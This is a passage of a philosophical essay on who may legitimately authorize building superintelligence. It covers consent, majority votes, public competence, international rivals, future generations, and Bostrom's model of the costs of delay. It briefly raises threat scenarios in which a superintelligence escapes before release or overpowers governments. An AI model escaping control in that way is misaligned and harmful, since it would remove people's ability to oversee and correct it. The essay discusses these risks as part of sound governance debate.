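Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, provides a way to judge whether those few people are entitled to make it. He writes about the power that search engines, social networks and AI systems have over how people deal with each other. Those who hold such power may use it properly, he argues, if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it. A company that wanted superintelligence in order to cure Alzheimer's disease, and followed strict, published safety rules while building it, would have a good end and a careful procedure, but it would still need to show who had put it in charge.

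Lazar's standards apply to the labs only if building superintelligence counts as exercising power over people. A lab could argue that it exercises no such power until it releases its system, just as a baker needs no authority to bake because nobody has to eat his bread. That argument is weak if the system could escape before release, or if governments would soon depend on it.

Some of these arguments could weaken while others still hold. If engineers proved that a superintelligence would never harm or rule anybody, the arguments from risk and authority would lose most of their force, but the bookkeeper could still ask for a say in what happens to her job.

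### Everyone's consent or a majority's vote?

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if everyone else votes for the operation. If building superintelligence required this kind of consent, any one of the world's eight billion people could block it. Almost no public policy would meet that standard. Governments set speed limits without every resident's agreement, even though some people will certainly die at those speeds.

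The rule also raises a problem for a ban. A woman with terminal cancer might want superintelligence built, despite the risk, because it could find a cure, and she has not consented to a law against building it. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than failing to save, so imposing a risk of killing her may need her consent more than a ban does. But a government that jails people for trying to build something that might cure her does more than fail to save her, because it stops others from trying.

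Majority authorization is less demanding than unanimous consent, because a majority can approve a plan even if the farmer refuses. The fact that somebody will always refuse therefore rules out only unanimous consent. Babies and people in comas cannot agree to anything, but that doesn't rule out majority authorization either, because parents, guardians and legislators regularly decide for them.

A majority cannot authorize everything. Most constitutions would stop 51% of voters from taking the other 49%'s houses, and a vote to build superintelligence might risk the losing side's lives. This is a good reason to require two-thirds or three-quarters of the vote, but it does not justify skipping the vote.

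### Inventors and customers

Thomas Edison didn't need permission to make a light bulb in his laboratory at Menlo Park, but to light part of Manhattan he had to lay cables under the streets, which required permission from the city's aldermen. In December 1880 he gave them a tour of the laboratory and a champagne supper, and they granted permission the following year.

Inventors have often been free to tinker until their inventions affected other people. Since 1938, American companies have had to show the government that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Congress imposed this requirement after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people.

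The best defence of inventing without permission is that people usually can't tell in advance which inventions will be useful, and mistakes are usually small enough to fix afterwards. Voters might well have rejected the first steam engines. But this defence depends on people surviving the mistakes. Congress could still legislate after a medicine turned out to be poisonous, and it might not be able to after a superintelligence escaped. Experimenting with superintelligence may also be dangerous in itself, unlike experimenting with a light bulb.

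The idea that customers have voted for AI by paying for it resembles the older claim that people consent to their government by staying in the country. In 1748 David Hume compared such people to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Likewise, nobody can escape superintelligence by cancelling a chatbot subscription. The argument from payment is a little stronger for someone who pays $200 a month and knows that the company is working towards superintelligence, but she has agreed only for herself.

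### Does the public know enough?

Few voters could explain how companies train a language model. The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks voters are incompetent enough to justify restricting who takes part in politics, and he might see superintelligence as a particularly good example of an issue they aren't competent to decide.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects several answers. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the belief that knowing more gives someone the right to rule. Robert Dahl argued that no group has ever shown the knowledge and virtue needed to act as guardians of everyone else. Rost points out that Dahl's argument might fail against a superintelligence, which could know enough. But the argument works well against the people building one, because they disagree widely about whether it will kill everyone.

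Experts also have no special knowledge of how much risk other people would accept. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to live the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. Since these decision-makers misjudged someone they knew, an AI executive will probably be even worse at judging what eight billion strangers would accept.

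Public ignorance is still a good argument against a snap referendum. It is a reason to give people briefings and months of discussion, as the Irish and Taiwanese assemblies did, though the AI companies say there isn't time for this.

### Against "democratizing AI"

One critic objects to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, has five objections to it:

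- It rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
- It duplicates institutions that already exist.
- It uses up so many resources that it leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted, and the participants will overlook problems or create new ones.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that made people ask for it.

He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

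These are good reasons not to ask a thousand people about every chatbot setting, but most of them are much weaker against a single vote on whether to build superintelligence. A vote in Congress costs little and uses an existing institution. It wouldn't be redundant, because Congress hasn't decided the question. Democratic legitimacy is also much more necessary for a system that could overpower governments than for a song recommender, which may not need it. The fourth objection still applies, since a majority can overlook a minority in one vote as easily as in fifty. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects more of the sceptics' case, arguing that eight common arguments against democratizing AI seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions.

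People may also fear that a majority will impose its values. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley describes a "homogenizing democracy", which looks for the good values that the majority supposedly shares and pushes minorities to go along with them. This is a serious worry if the public writes one constitution for every chatbot in the country, but a vote on whether to build superintelligence wouldn't require anyone to share the majority's religion or politics.

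A government might also abuse the powers it needs to enforce a refusal. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and move the world in a more totalitarian direction. *An International Agreement* concedes that its proposed treaty carries some authoritarian risk, though in its view less risk than the world faces now. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards as a wartime measure in 1939, and police were still demanding them in December 1950, more than five years after the war, when a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The government abolished the cards in 1952, after his case had embarrassed it.

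A legislature could make datacenter inspectors' powers expire unless it renewed them. If it forgot to renew them, the ban would remain without anyone to enforce it. But whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power to abuse than an inspector would.

### Rivals and secrets

The Japanese government attacked Pearl Harbor without asking its people. The United States still followed its own democratic process in that emergency. Congress voted on war the next day, and the House approved it by 388 to 1.

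Still, refusing permission is much riskier when a rival won't ask its own people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that states seeking more international influence will drive the development of the most powerful AIs and demand AI that serves their own interests. Landemore and Tang hope to persuade rivals that each would wait if the others did, but an American voter may reasonably doubt that the others would.

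Suppose she is right, and China will build superintelligence whatever Americans do. Building it first might then count as self-defence, which justifies things that would otherwise be wrong. But self-defence usually justifies endangering bystanders much less readily than endangering attackers. If an American superintelligence could kill Indonesians, the threat from China doesn't settle what Americans owe them. Americans could argue that Indonesians would be safer with an American system than with a Chinese one. That might be true, and Indonesians are in a good position to judge whether they believe it.

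A public vote would not have to give away secrets, though some people object that it would. Congress could vote on superintelligence without seeing the AI's design, just as the House of Commons voted 472 to 117 in July 2016 to renew Britain's nuclear submarines without knowing where they patrol.

### People who cannot vote

No country's voters can speak for everyone. Even India's electorate, the world's largest at roughly 970 million people, is less than an eighth of humanity, and future people can't vote.

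A national vote cannot amount to humanity's consent, because the risk also falls on people in other countries and people not yet born. The vote would still have some value, since Americans can authorize an American company to expose them to their own share of the risk. A company's board has an even weaker claim to humanity's consent, because it speaks for its shareholders. A treaty or a global assembly could include more people, but not the unborn.

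A disaster caused by superintelligence could prevent future people from ever existing, while a permanent ban could leave them poorer and sicker than they need to be. A later generation could reverse a ban, provided that the ban allows it, but could not undo an extinction. So those who decide on behalf of future people have some reason to require more evidence to approve superintelligence than to refuse it.

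### Nine months is a long time in AI

Amodei's complaint that legislatures are slow is easy to express in numbers. One measure of AI progress is the longest task an AI can usually complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for it. Suppose that this length doubles about every four months. After *m* months it has grown by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/4</sup>, so an AI that can do one working day's task at the start of a public decision will have improved a great deal by the end:

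| Decision process | Time taken | Growth | Longest task at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A vote in a legislature with a 90-day deadline | 3 months | 1.7 times | 13 hours |
| A citizens' assembly | 9 months | 4.8 times | 38 hours, about a working week |
| The same assembly, with a referendum a year later | 21 months | 38 times | 304 hours, nearly eight working weeks |

Members of the nine-month assembly would hear evidence about an AI system that can do a day's work, but by the time they reported, systems would be able to do a week's work. Some of what the members had learned would be out of date, although a system that handles tasks nearly five times as long isn't necessarily five times as dangerous.

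This counts heavily against calling an assembly only when superintelligence is nearly ready, but much less against an early vote. Suppose a legislature wants an answer before AI can do a month's work, or 160 hours. A nine-month assembly would have to begin when AI can do about 34 hours' work. If AI progress might speed up so that the doubling time shrinks to two months, the assembly would have to begin earlier, at about seven hours.

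An early vote has drawbacks too. Voters know less about the system they are judging, and Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Early approval should therefore expire or depend on later tests.

The other solution is to stop development while people decide, as Cambridge did with the riskier DNA experiments in 1976. The technology then can't advance before the assembly reaches a decision, however long that takes, but the delay also has drawbacks.

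### What delay costs

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeded, people's risk of death could stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would mean living about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that it immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy if

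(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom then lets the builder wait while research makes the system safer. If *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls, the best delay in years is

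*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

where *m* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *n* is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). A result below zero means that the builder should start at once. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Best delay |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | None |
| 10% | About 5 weeks |
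| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 7.3 years |

With more realistic assumptions, he often finds it best to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can test the real system, before deploying it fully.

A nine-month vote would fit into such a pause. About 46 million people die in nine months, or nearly 0.6% of the world's population. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points, it saves more lives on average than are lost by waiting, even if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths from its first day. If the risk is 20% and safety work lowers it by a fifth each year, nine months of work removes about three percentage points, so the delay saves far more lives than are lost. If the risk is 1% and falls at the same rate, nine months removes only 0.15 points, and more lives are lost than saved. A vote held before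 the system is ready would cause no delay.

The moral objection to the argument concerns who decides. Bostrom writes that the patient's choice depends on her tolerance for risk and on how much she values later years compared with earlier ones. With superintelligence, billions of patients share one operation. He acknowledges that their interests conflict, and that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. His formula gives different people different limits on acceptable risk, but it doesn't determine whose limit should apply. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, for example, an 85-year-old with six years left should accept a risk of up to 77%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%.

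People may also disagree with what a formula recommends for them. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in the present circumstances abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. In the introduction to an online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

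He does raise one problem that is especially awkward for supporters of public control. A short pause could become a permanent ban if the people who decide when to end it are always healthy enough to prefer waiting. A committee of fit 50-year-olds might put off superintelligence every year while older people died. Whether a public vote would be better depends partly on who takes part. In many countries the old vote more often than the young, and a referendum would count every vote equally. A citizens' assembly that met for nine months would lose some of its sickest members before the end, so its organizers would need to let them take part from the hospital.
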